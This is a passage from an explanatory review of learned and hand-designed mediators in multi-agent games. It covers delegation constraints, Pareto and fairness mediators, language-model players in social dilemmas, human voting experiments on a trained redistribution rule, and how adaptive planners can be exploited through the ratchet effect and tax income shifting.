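where *rᵢ* is the reward just received and γ, here 0.99, discounts later rewards. The critic's loss is δ*ᵢ*², and the actor's loss is −δ*ᵢ* log π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability it gave to the action it took. If a player expects 1 from a one-move game and gets 2, the error is 1 and training makes that action more likely. Players learn only from their own experience and share no weights, which rules out cooperation that comes from having identical networks. The basic mediator adds up the errors of all the coalition's members.

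Nothing in that basic objective makes players want to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints, where *Vᵢ*(*C*) is player *i*'s value when the coalition is *C*:

- **Incentive compatibility:** averaged over the coalitions that *i* joins, *Vᵢ*(*C*) must be at least *Vᵢ*(*C* without *i*).
- **Encouragement:** averaged over the coalitions that *i* stays out of, *Vᵢ*(*C* with *i*) must be at least *Vᵢ*(*C*).

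The first constraint stops members from losing by joining, and the second stops outsiders from gaining by staying out. Both use averages because players choose before they know who else will delegate. To check the constraints, the mediator's critic estimates values for players inside and outside the coalition, so it needs every player's observations and rewards during training.

A mediator could always satisfy both constraints by copying what the players would have done anyway. To find something better, Ivanov and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights that penalise violations. When the mediator chooses an action for member *i*, it maximises

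members' total reward + λ*ᵢ* × *i*'s reward − Σ*ⱼ* μ*ⱼ* × outsider *j*'s reward.

The multipliers change during training. For incentive compatibility, the rule is

log λ*ᵢ* ← log λ*ᵢ* − α[*Vᵢ*(*C*) − *Vᵢ*(*C* without *i*)],

where α is a step size. If player *i* would do better outside, λ*ᵢ* rises and the mediator gives more weight to that player's reward. A similar rule raises μ*ⱼ* when outsider *j* is doing better than it would inside. The method makes no assumption about the players' learning algorithm except that they become more likely to take actions that pay them more.

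### When players refuse

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator trained only for welfare needs no constraints. In the version tested, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 7 and the other gets −5. Without a mediator, players cooperated less than 0.5% of the time. With one, they delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated for 98% of players when both had delegated, but for only about 1% when only one had, so it had learned the delegation contract described earlier. These figures are averages over 50 runs.

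The second player has more reason to refuse in another game, which gives it an extra action, Sacrifice:

| Sacrifice game | C | D | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Welfare is highest, at 5, when the second player sacrifices itself. The welfare-only mediator learned to choose this outcome 85% of the time when both players delegated. The second player therefore delegated only 0.2% of the time, and both players kept defecting, with a welfare of about 2.

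Incentive compatibility fixes this. If the mediator cooperates for both players half the time and sacrifices the second player otherwise, that player averages 1, as much as it gets by defecting. Welfare is then 4.5, the most a mediator can achieve when the second player is free to refuse. The multiplier λ steers training towards this mixture. Mutual cooperation is worth 4 + 2λ to the mediator and sacrificing the second player is worth 5, so the mediator prefers sacrifice when λ is below 1/2 and cooperation when it is above. In the experiments, the mediator cooperated for both players about 60% of the time, both players delegated at least 98% of the time, and welfare was about 4.35.

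Ivanov and colleagues describe their mediator as fair because delegating gives each player at least the payoff of acting alone. This is a weak standard, since at the ideal mixture the first player's payoff rises from 1 to 3.5 while the second player's doesn't rise.

### Free riders

Encouragement matters when a player can benefit from other players' cooperation without joining them. In the public good game, each player can keep its one unit or contribute it to a pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. With three players and a pool that doubles, each player gains 1 if all contribute, but a contributor gets back only 2/3 of its own unit.

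A welfare-only mediator contributes whenever at least two players delegate. If exactly two do, each gains 1/3 and the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out. The best constrained mediator contributes for a pair only 75% of the time. This reduces the outsider's gain to 1, so it no longer profits from staying out. It also reduces the gain of each player in the pair to 1/4, but this reduction no longer applies once all three delegate.

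(Ivanov and colleagues state that two-player games always satisfy encouragement. Chicken is a counterexample. If one player delegates and the other always defects, a mediator that cares only about its member will yield, and the outsider gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get if both delegated.)

The table gives average rewards over ten runs, on a scale from 0 if nobody contributes to 1 if everybody does. The share of players delegating is in brackets.

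| Players | Pool multiplied by | No mediator | Welfare only | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.652 (66%) | 0.891 (92%) |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 (16%) | 0.827 (96%) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.014 (12%) | 0.817 (93%) |

With three players, the constrained mediator contributed for a pair 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. Ivanov and colleagues find this precision surprising and attribute it to players exploiting the mediator as soon as it becomes too generous. The small excess could explain why some players stayed out. At 77%, joining and staying out give a player the same expected reward when each of the other players delegates about 93% of the time, close to the observed rate of 92%.

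In the larger games, the welfare-only mediator scored far below what was possible in equilibrium. With ten players, a coalition of six could hold together. Each member would gain 0.2, and if one left, the other five would gain nothing by contributing, so the mediator could stop contributing for them. That coalition would score 0.6, but the learners scored 0.005, so they evidently failed to form or keep a large enough group.

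Another way to stop free riding is to make the agreement void unless everyone joins. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) trains players to propose commitments that bind only if all of them accept, and reports better results than mediated learning. But if 25 players each accepted 93% of the time, independently, the commitments would bind in fewer than one round in five, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' mediator can keep cooperating when a few players drop out.

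### Longer commitments

A longer window lets the mediator ask a player to accept a loss now for a gain later. Ivanov and colleagues test this in a two-move game. Mutual cooperation gives the first player −1 and the second player 4 on the first move, and gives each of them 2 on the second. Mutual defection gives both players 0 on either move. When players could decide before each move whether to delegate, the first player delegated on the first move only 1% of the time. When one decision covered both moves, it delegated 99% of the time, because cooperation over both moves gave it a total of 1, compared with 0 for mutual defection.

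They also tested a ten-turn public good game in which players contribute half of what they own each turn and keep their earnings for later turns. The pool doubles with three players and grows fivefold with ten. The table uses the same scale as before.

| Players | One-turn window, welfare only | One-turn window, constraints | Ten-turn window, welfare only | Ten-turn window, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
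| 3 | 0.145 | 0.478 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.729 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

The longer window made the constraints almost unnecessary. Ivanov and colleagues explain that with a longer window, the mediator only has to satisfy players on average over the ten turns. The payoffs in the three-player game suggest that it also makes learning easier. On the first turn, a player who stays out while the others contribute ends with 1.67 units, compared with 1.5 for joining. Over ten turns, staying out leads to about 16 units and joining to about 58. A player who chooses once for the whole game can compare the ten-turn totals directly, while one who chooses every turn has to learn that free riding now makes everyone poorer later.

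The price of a longer window is a weaker right to refuse, because a player who regrets delegating must wait until the window ends.

### The Pareto mediator

Some earlier delegation schemes punish anyone who refuses, even at the expense of the players who delegated. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose a gentler rule:

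1. Every player submits an action and states whether it delegates.
2. The mediator calculates what each player would earn if all the submitted actions went ahead.
3. If at least two players delegate, the mediator looks for new actions that leave none of them worse off than in step 2, and picks the ones with the highest total payoff for the delegating players. The other players' actions stand.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players end up submitting "defect" and delegating. Their submitted actions would give each player a payoff of 1, so the mediator replaces them with mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. The mediator doesn't help a player who submits "cooperate" against a delegating defector, because any change would lower the defector's payoff of 4.

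McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player games, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly. They also prove that any equilibrium without randomness in which both players delegate has at least as much welfare as any such equilibrium of the original game. The first result fails with more players, as the three-player public good game shows. If all three submit "keep" and only two delegate, the mediator contributes for those two, and the outsider again gains 4/3 instead of 1. Neither the Pareto rule nor incentive compatibility removes this temptation to free ride. The Pareto rule ensures that members do at least as well as if nobody had delegated, while incentive compatibility compares their payoff with what they would get by leaving alone.

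In the tests, players learned by trial and error and could delegate to either a Pareto mediator or a punishing one. The punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator in random games with two players and two actions, but did worse than it as the games grew. While players are still exploring, they rarely all delegate at once, so a player who delegates to the punishing mediator usually loses some of its own reward to punish someone who didn't.

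A restaurant-booking game tested what happens when the mediator misjudges players' preferences. The game had 300 restaurants with 1 to 10 places each, and the mediator predicted diners' tastes from Yelp reviews. When its predictions were exact, total reward was close to that of a central planner who assigned everyone a table. When tastes the mediator couldn't see outweighed its predictions, the Pareto mediator did much better than the planner, because players could refuse bad assignments. It also did better than having no mediator. But players who delegated then had no real guarantee against ending up worse off, because the mediator checked for this using its own mistaken predictions.

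The largest test was two-player Cleanup, with players trained by PPO who could delegate only at the start, for the whole episode. They learned always to delegate to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing mediator. Delegating to the Pareto mediator raised both the average reward and the worse-off player's reward. However, this mediator played a policy trained beforehand to maximise total reward and didn't check that each player gained. The worse-off player's gain was therefore observed in this game but doesn't follow from the rule.

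### Choosing fair leaders

The right to refuse gives players a minimum payoff but not a fair share of the gains. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi put fairness into the mediator's objective instead. In their games, one player leads and the others respond in a fixed, predictable way. The mediator chooses the leader at each stage and tries to maximise the expected total reward of the worst-off player.

Suppose two people repeatedly choose between a film, which gives them rewards of 2 and 1, and a ballet, which gives them 1 and 2. If the film lover always leads, their total rewards after two rounds are 4 and 2. If they take turns leading, each gets 3.

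Alternating leaders isn't always enough. In the paper's version of Chicken, a leader who goes straight gets 7 and the follower gets 2, but if the leader brakes, both get 6. Over four rounds, selfish leaders who take turns get 18 each, while leaders who brake would get 24 each. The mediator therefore adds the players' past rewards to its estimates of their future rewards. A leader who goes straight then has the higher total, so the mediator lets the other player lead next. Because leading is valuable, a leader does better by braking and keeping the lead.

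This incentive disappears in the last round. In a test with a simplified mediator, a player learned to brake in the first three rounds and go straight in the fourth. To prevent this, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also let the mediator threaten to transfer reward between the players after the final round. In Chicken, the transfer can be up to 5, which would leave a leader who went straight with 2. With this threat, the player braked in all four rounds.

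The full method reached the fairest possible outcome in Chicken with two and four players, and came close in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players have to lead in turn. Fixed leaders, alternation and voting all did worse. In a grid game, leaders could collect resources worth 5 to themselves and 1 to their followers, or resources worth 4 to everyone. When every leader had a selfish option, only the full method consistently led them to choose the fair one. Each result comes from five runs.

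Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also prove convergence to an optimally fair outcome, but under strong conditions. The players and the mediator must know the game completely, leading must always be better in the long run, and each player must have exactly one action in each state that maximises its chances of leading again. The players cannot decline the mediator's choice of leader, so they depend on it having the right objective.

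### What refusal protects against

A player that can refuse can stop a mediator from sacrificing it indefinitely or acting on a mistaken idea of what the player wants. But the option to refuse doesn't produce cooperation by itself. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) finds that an option to exit makes players more willing to accept a commitment, but many then leave the game instead of cooperating.

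Refusal also protects slow learners less. Suppose the mediator in the Sacrifice game gains the players' trust and then starts sacrificing the second player every time. That player now loses 1 per round by delegating instead of defecting. If it starts out delegating 98.2% of the time, as in the experiments, and follows its exact policy gradient with a step size of 1, it takes about 63 updates to bring that rate down to 50%. Starting from 99.9%, it takes about 1,000, because policy-gradient learners change slowly when they choose one action almost every time.

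Players can also misjudge the mediator. In Cleanup, players had mostly encountered a punishing mediator's punishments, so they rejected it, even though its cooperative policy would have served them well if both had delegated. A player can also trust a mediator too much if its good experiences come from situations that no longer apply. Publishing the mediator's rule would help, as in the experiments where Tewolde and colleagues have language models propose mediators and vote on them.

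Finally, the right to refuse gives little protection to a player with a bad alternative. If mutual defection in the Sacrifice game gave a payoff of 0.2 instead of 1, the second player would accept a mediator that cooperated for both players only 10% of the time and sacrificed the second player otherwise. Welfare would rise from 4.5 to 4.9, while the second player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.2. A mediator can also make the alternative worse, because it controls the actions of everyone who has delegated. In the three-player public good game, it could withhold contributions when only two players delegate, which would reduce the outsider's gain from 4/3 to zero.

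## Experiments with language models and people

In the simulations so far, players could learn what a mediator does only by playing under it. Language models and people can read its rule before they play, and people can also adapt as they go. Experiments with both groups have covered only part of the problem. Those with language models used a short table or the solution to a linear program as the mediator, and the players' weights never changed. In the experiments with people, researchers trained a mediator on simulated players and then froze it.

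### Language models that propose their own mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested language models in four dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less than it.
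- The public goods game works as in the delegation simulations, here with three players and a pool that grows by half.
- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest with the second, who decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives both players 10, but the second player can keep everything and get 20. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

Self-interested reasoning leads to defection in all four games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, naming 4 is never worse than naming 5. Once nobody names 5, naming 3 is never worse than naming 4, and once nobody names 4, naming 2 is never worse than naming 3.

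The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and the actions were labelled A0 and A1 so that the models couldn't recognise them by the names "cooperate" and "defect". Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

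The researchers compared mediation with three other ways to support cooperation. With *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, partners change every round, but players can see their new partner's record. With *contracts*, the players agree on how much a player who takes each action will pay to or receive from the others.

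Mediation works as follows:

1. Each model proposes a table that gives the mediator's action for every possible number of delegating players.
2. The models vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins. A random draw breaks ties.
3. The models read the winning table and decide whether to delegate or act for themselves.

Contracts go through the same proposal and vote, but they take effect only if every player then accepts.

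The mediator is therefore a fixed rule after the vote, and no part of the procedure trains it. The players don't learn either, except that in repeated play their prompts include earlier rounds. The study tests whether language models can write a good delegation contract and recognise one. It doesn't test what happens when a mediator and its players train together.

#### How often they cooperated

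The paper's results tables give average payoffs, from which we can infer how the players behaved. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. Similar arithmetic works in the other games. In the trust game, the total payoff depends only on whether the first player invests, and in the Traveler's Dilemma, the average payoff equals the lower of the two numbers the players choose.

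| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: contributions | Trust: first player invests | Traveler's Dilemma: average lower number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 3.1 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2.1 |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% | 4.0 |
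| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% | 4.1 |

Mediation and contracts did best overall. Without a mechanism, most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in games other than the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism here can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also needs the fuller records. The theorem doesn't establish which mechanism will work best, because universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them. In practice, the fuller records made players slightly less cooperative.

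Mediation had the most trouble with free riders in the public goods game. If the mediator contributes for two players, the third gets 2 by staying out but only 1.5 by delegating. A mediator that follows a table with one action for each number of delegating players can prevent this free riding only if it contributes solely when all three delegate. Cooperation then ends if any one player refuses. If each player delegated 78% of the time, independently of the others, all three would delegate only 47% of the time.

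#### Which models did well

The next table shows each model's average score across the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The reputation column is for the version that shows only the partner's own record.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
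| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The scores are payoffs, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model cooperated more. The Gemini models scored above 1 with contracts because other players paid them. GPT-4o scored below 0 without a mechanism because the others exploited its cooperation.

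GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the mediator's table was sound. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was the best choice and still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in contract games.

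Some of the proposals were also bad. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that cooperates for a lone delegating player gives the other player a reason to stay out and defect, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Everyone delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. However, a group needs only one good proposal, provided it wins the vote.

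Even a good mediator can leave a player with some reason not to delegate. In the trust game, if the second player is going to share without delegating, the first player gets 10 by investing directly but only 6 by delegating to a mediator that refuses to invest when only one player delegates. No table can make delegating the best choice for both players in every case, so each has to expect the other to delegate too.

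#### Selection instead of learning

The closest the study comes to learning is a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and at each of 1,000 steps its share grows or shrinks according to its payoff against the current population.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With mediation, the score rose from 0.70 to 1.00, and with repetition and with contracts it ended just below 1. GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate, did worst in the final population under mediation.

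This is encouraging because selection for higher payoffs destroys cooperation in the original games. But the models never change, and several delegated reliably from the start. The simulation therefore does not test the hardest case for learners, where almost no agent delegates at first.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Each side also has to choose which model to deploy, and the best choice may depend on what the other side deploys. In the position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (May 2026), Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that this choice is itself a game and that mediators should intervene in it, before the agents meet.

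Their opening example has two companies whose agents negotiate a contract. Each company can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which slightly increases the total gain but shifts bargaining power towards company 2. With invented but plausible costs, three of the eight possible outcomes are:

| Company 1 uses | Company 2 uses | Company 1 gets | Company 2 gets | Welfare |
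|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | Cheap model and tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong model | Strong model | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap model | Cheap model | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Company 1 always does better with the cheap model, and company 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would get more if they used strong models without the tool. If the negotiation platform bans the tool, both companies use the cheap model in equilibrium, and welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Company 1 gets all of the gain, while company 2's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85.

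A platform could also subsidise some of the companies' choices, recommend a combination of choices, or control what the companies know about its users. It would then be using payment and advice to influence the companies instead of their agents.

#### A case study with bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz then use data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and Alice's model makes the first offer. Their payoffs are averages over many versions of the game, which differ in things such as how long it lasts and what the agents know.

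In the only equilibrium, Alice deploys Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob deploys Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice gets about 0.047 and Bob 0.026, for a welfare of 0.073. The paper tests two mediators.

One restriction limits both sides to Gemini models, which raises welfare by about 11%, but it works only if the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model is available, there is another equilibrium in which both sides choose it, and welfare is lower than with no restriction. A platform would therefore need fairly exact knowledge of the payoffs before deciding which models to ban.

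The other mediator recommends a pair of models and gives vouchers to users who follow its advice. A linear program chooses the probabilities and the vouchers together, using the obedience inequalities with payments added. Welfare rises to 0.0952, a gain of about 30%. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, so the gain after paying for them is about 20%. (As printed, two of the smaller vouchers belong to pairs that the mediator never recommends. Moving them to pairs that it does recommend changes neither the cost nor the incentives.)

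Neither mediator learns, and Alice's and Bob's choices are calculated from real bargaining data, not observed in users choosing models under these rules. The calculation treats the measured averages as exact. With 169 pairs of models and payoffs of a few hundredths, small errors in the averages could change which pair is the equilibrium.

#### Should anyone intervene?

Madmon and Tennenholtz also respond to one objection that markets for AI agents may correct themselves, and that a badly designed intervention could discourage experimentation or make outcomes worse. They agree that not every interaction needs a mediator, and call for ways to identify the conditions that justify one, such as large differences in information or power. They also want mediators to explain their rules, so that the people affected can judge them. The Gemini restriction supports the concern about badly designed interventions,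 since leaving one extra model on the list could turn a gain into a loss.

Another objection is that mediation can leave people who were doing well worse off, or harm outsiders such as the developers of a banned model. The paper's reply is to build these concerns into the design, for example by requiring that no participant loses, or by counting affected developers as players. The paper's opening example would fail the first requirement, because banning the tool leaves company 2 slightly worse off. A platform may also have a commercial reason to restrict its users to one provider's models, which an outsider could find hard to distinguish from concern for welfare.

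### A rule that people voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a mediator and then tested it on people playing for real money. Four people play ten rounds of the game that Balaguer and colleagues adapted for their own mechanism. In each round, one player, the head, gets 10 coins, and the other three get equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Every player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the mediator divides it among the players.

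The researchers compared the trained rule with three standard ones. Suppose the head puts in 5 of its 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, which the standard rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
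| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A first experiment with 756 people showed that each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because people could free ride. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose, but the head stayed much richer. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the head did not and had little reason to, since putting in 5 coins returned only 2.5.

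#### How they trained it

Training directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much, so Koster and colleagues used a loop:

1. They recorded people playing the game.
2. They trained recurrent neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted.
3. They trained the mediator by policy gradient to win as many of these virtual players' votes as possible.
4. They tested it on new people and added the results to their data, then repeated the process.

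The mediator's goal is to win votes, whereas the planners in earlier simulations maximised the sum of payoffs. The learners in those simulations followed the gradient of their own reward, but the virtual players change their contributions during a game because they imitate people who did.

The resulting rule mostly pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they contribute. Unlike the liberal egalitarian rule, it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers could see this by plotting the whole rule as a surface, because the mediator has no memory. Being able to inspect a neural mediator this way is unusual, and it would be much harder in a game with more states.

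#### The votes

People played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for another paid game. The first three rows of this table come from an experiment with 2,508 people.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 421 of 736 (57%) |
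| Human referees | 63% of 244 voters |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the players' holdings were. The trained rule got 64.5% of the vote when everyone had 10 coins and 54.5% when the poorer players had 6 or 8. When they had fewer than 6, it got 47.4%, which was not reliably different from 50%.

A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), describes the human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund among virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees gave less than the trained rule did to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. This comparison used only one distribution of coins, with 10 for the head player and 4 for each of the others.

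A majority vote also has limits as a goal. Three of the four players are in the same position, so a rule can win the vote even if the head does badly. People who dislike the result can contribute less, but they can't leave the game.

### Do simulated players predict people?

The rival trained on self-interested players provides the most direct test of whether results from simulations carry over to people. Koster and colleagues trained it the same way, except that its virtual players learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people.

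When players had unequal coins, this rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and neglected the head. People playing the head soon stopped contributing, which left less to share, and even the poorer players lost out. The total gain was lower than under the rule trained on imitations of people. With equal coins, the two rules did almost equally well, and the one trained on imitations got 71 of 148 votes. Self-interested learners therefore seem to be an adequate stand-in for people when coins are equal, but not when they are unequal.

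*The Good Shepherd* had a more favourable result with a mechanism that also learned from self-interested simulated players. Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism over ten learning steps at a time, then tested it on 236 groups of four people who played for ten rounds. Each group played first with equal division and then with two other rules. The players had endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and earned a bonus that depended on their returns. The mechanism's results with people were consistent with those in simulation, where it had beaten four standard rules.

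The objectives may explain part of the difference. This mechanism maximised total welfare, which was higher when the richest player kept contributing. The one that failed was optimised to win votes, and the three poorer players were enough for a majority.

The test with people also has a serious weakness. When someone dropped out, the software made random choices in their place, and these made up 39% of all responses. The researchers later removed the random choices from the analysis, but that doesn't undo their effect on the remaining players, who had been responding to a partner that contributed at random.

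#### A resource that has to last

In both of these games, players get new coins regardless of what happened before. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which a mediator gives resources to several people who can return them with interest or keep them. If people return too little, the common pool eventually runs out. So the mediator has to decide whom to trust, and a mistake in one round affects what it can give out later.

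They again trained neural networks to behave like human players and used them as a simulated economy. The mediator learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the players' total return rather than their votes, with the aim of sustaining contributions from real people. This setting is closer to the sequential games in which planners have struggled, because what people do now changes what is available to everyone later.

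### Deployment and longer use

All these trained mediators operated in experiments, whereas hand-written ones are already common. For example, Tewolde and colleagues describe drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes, which allows it to coordinate them. But this example is not evidence about a mediator whose rule comes from training against its users. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work on learned auctions and tax policies.

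Researchers are also applying language models to economic policy; Tewolde and colleagues cite *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) as an example. CoopEval leaves open whether players who can recognise a good rule still cooperate when the rule keeps changing, a question that would arise if a planner and players all reasoned in language. For future work, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose large simulations in which people choose agents, a mediator intervenes and the agents then interact.

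Ten rounds are also too few to show how people would adapt over months. The rule in the 2022 study pays almost nothing to those who contribute less than half their coins, so experienced players have a reason to find that threshold and stay just above it. If many did, contributions could settle well below what newcomers would contribute. The experiments can't rule this out, because people learned each rule only by playing under it and then moved on to another.

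The stakes were also low. Human players could lose part of a small bonus, and the language models played for points with no further consequences. People who depend on a mediator for their income may study it more carefully or refuse to experiment. A company that withdraws from a real platform also takes its business with it, which is a larger consequence than the few coins a head player loses by no longer contributing in a ten-round game.

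Finally, the players had no reason to think about how the mediator learns. The models in CoopEval knew the mediator's exact rule, but that rule did not come from training. The people in the 2022 study voted once, and their votes decided what they would play next. Those votes also went into the data for later versions of the mediator. Someone who knew this might vote against a good rule, hoping for a better one, and the virtual players would then learn to imitate that vote.

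## How players can exploit a mediator

Players can exploit any mediator that adapts to them, because what they do now affects the rule they will face later. For example, a voter might reject a good rule in the hope of getting a better one. To do this, a player has to look further ahead than the gradient learners in most of the simulations do.

### Holding back to keep the payments coming

Suppose the column player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs always cooperates. A planner pays the row player 3 for each cooperative act while the row player's cooperation rate is below 60%, and it never fines anyone. This schedule is invented, but the planner of Baumann and colleagues also stopped rewarding cooperation once it became common.

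While the payments last, the row player earns 6 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If it cooperates half the time, it averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 a round. If it always cooperates, the payments stop and it earns 3.

| Row player's cooperation rate | Row player's average payoff | Planner's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| 59% | 5.18 | 1.77 |
| 60% | 3.40 | 0 |
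| 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

The row player does best by staying just below the threshold. The planner then spends 1.77 a round to raise welfare by 1.18 over what it would be if the player always defected. Economists call this kind of restraint the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results now lead to worse terms later.

A policy-gradient learner wouldn't plan this, because it responds only to the current payments. Below the threshold, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting, so it cooperates more. Above the threshold, defecting earns 1 more, so it cooperates less. If the planner reacts at once, the learner hovers around 60% and receives payments about a third of the time. It averages 4, no more than it would get by always defecting. A far-sighted player anticipates the planner's response, so it can stop at 59%.

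Fining defectors above the threshold makes the difference larger. A fine of 3 would push the gradient learner to full cooperation, where it earns 3. The far-sighted player would never cross the threshold, so it would avoid the fine and still average 5.18. All the players in the 2018 simulations were one-step gradient learners, so the planner was never tested against a far-sighted one. Baumann and colleagues note that players in adversarial settings may want to conceal their inner workings. The planner would then have to judge them by their behaviour, which they can fake.

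### Shifting income between tax years

Simulated workers have learned to exploit a trained planner's tax rule. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set tax rates in a simulated economy, a later version of which Yang and colleagues used to test MetaGrad. An episode lasts ten tax years, and the planner sets new rates at the start of each year. The workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income, and so paid less tax than they would have on a steady income.

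Shifting income between years lowers a worker's total tax when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose a worker pays 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. Earning 100 in each of two years costs 40 + 40 = 80 in tax, while earning 200 in one year and nothing in the next costs 40 + 10 = 50. If the two rates are swapped, earning 100 each year costs 20 and earning 200 in one year costs 50, so the worker has no reason to shift income.

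The simulations fit this explanation. The workers shifted income under the trained planner and under the Saez formula, a standard result from tax theory, and both set lower rates on some higher brackets. In a later version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did not see income shifting under a schedule based on US federal rates, which rise with income.

Workers kept shifting income after the planner's policy had converged. The 2020 paper reports only that the planner "remains effective" despite this, with a product of equality and productivity 16% higher than under the Saez formula. The 2021 version reports a gain of 12% in a similar four-worker economy, and the abstract of the journal article by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) also says the improvement came despite tax gaming.

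The planner may have had no incentive to stop the tax avoidance. It trained alongside the workers, so any harm that avoidance did to welfare already lowered its reward, but nothing penalised avoidance itself. Rates that rise with income would have removed the workers' motive, but the US schedule, which has such rates, did worse overall. Taxing each worker's average income over the ten years would also have removed the motive, but the planner could only set rates for one year at a time. Zheng and colleagues don't report a run in which workers couldn't shift income, so nobody knows how much the avoidance reduced welfare.

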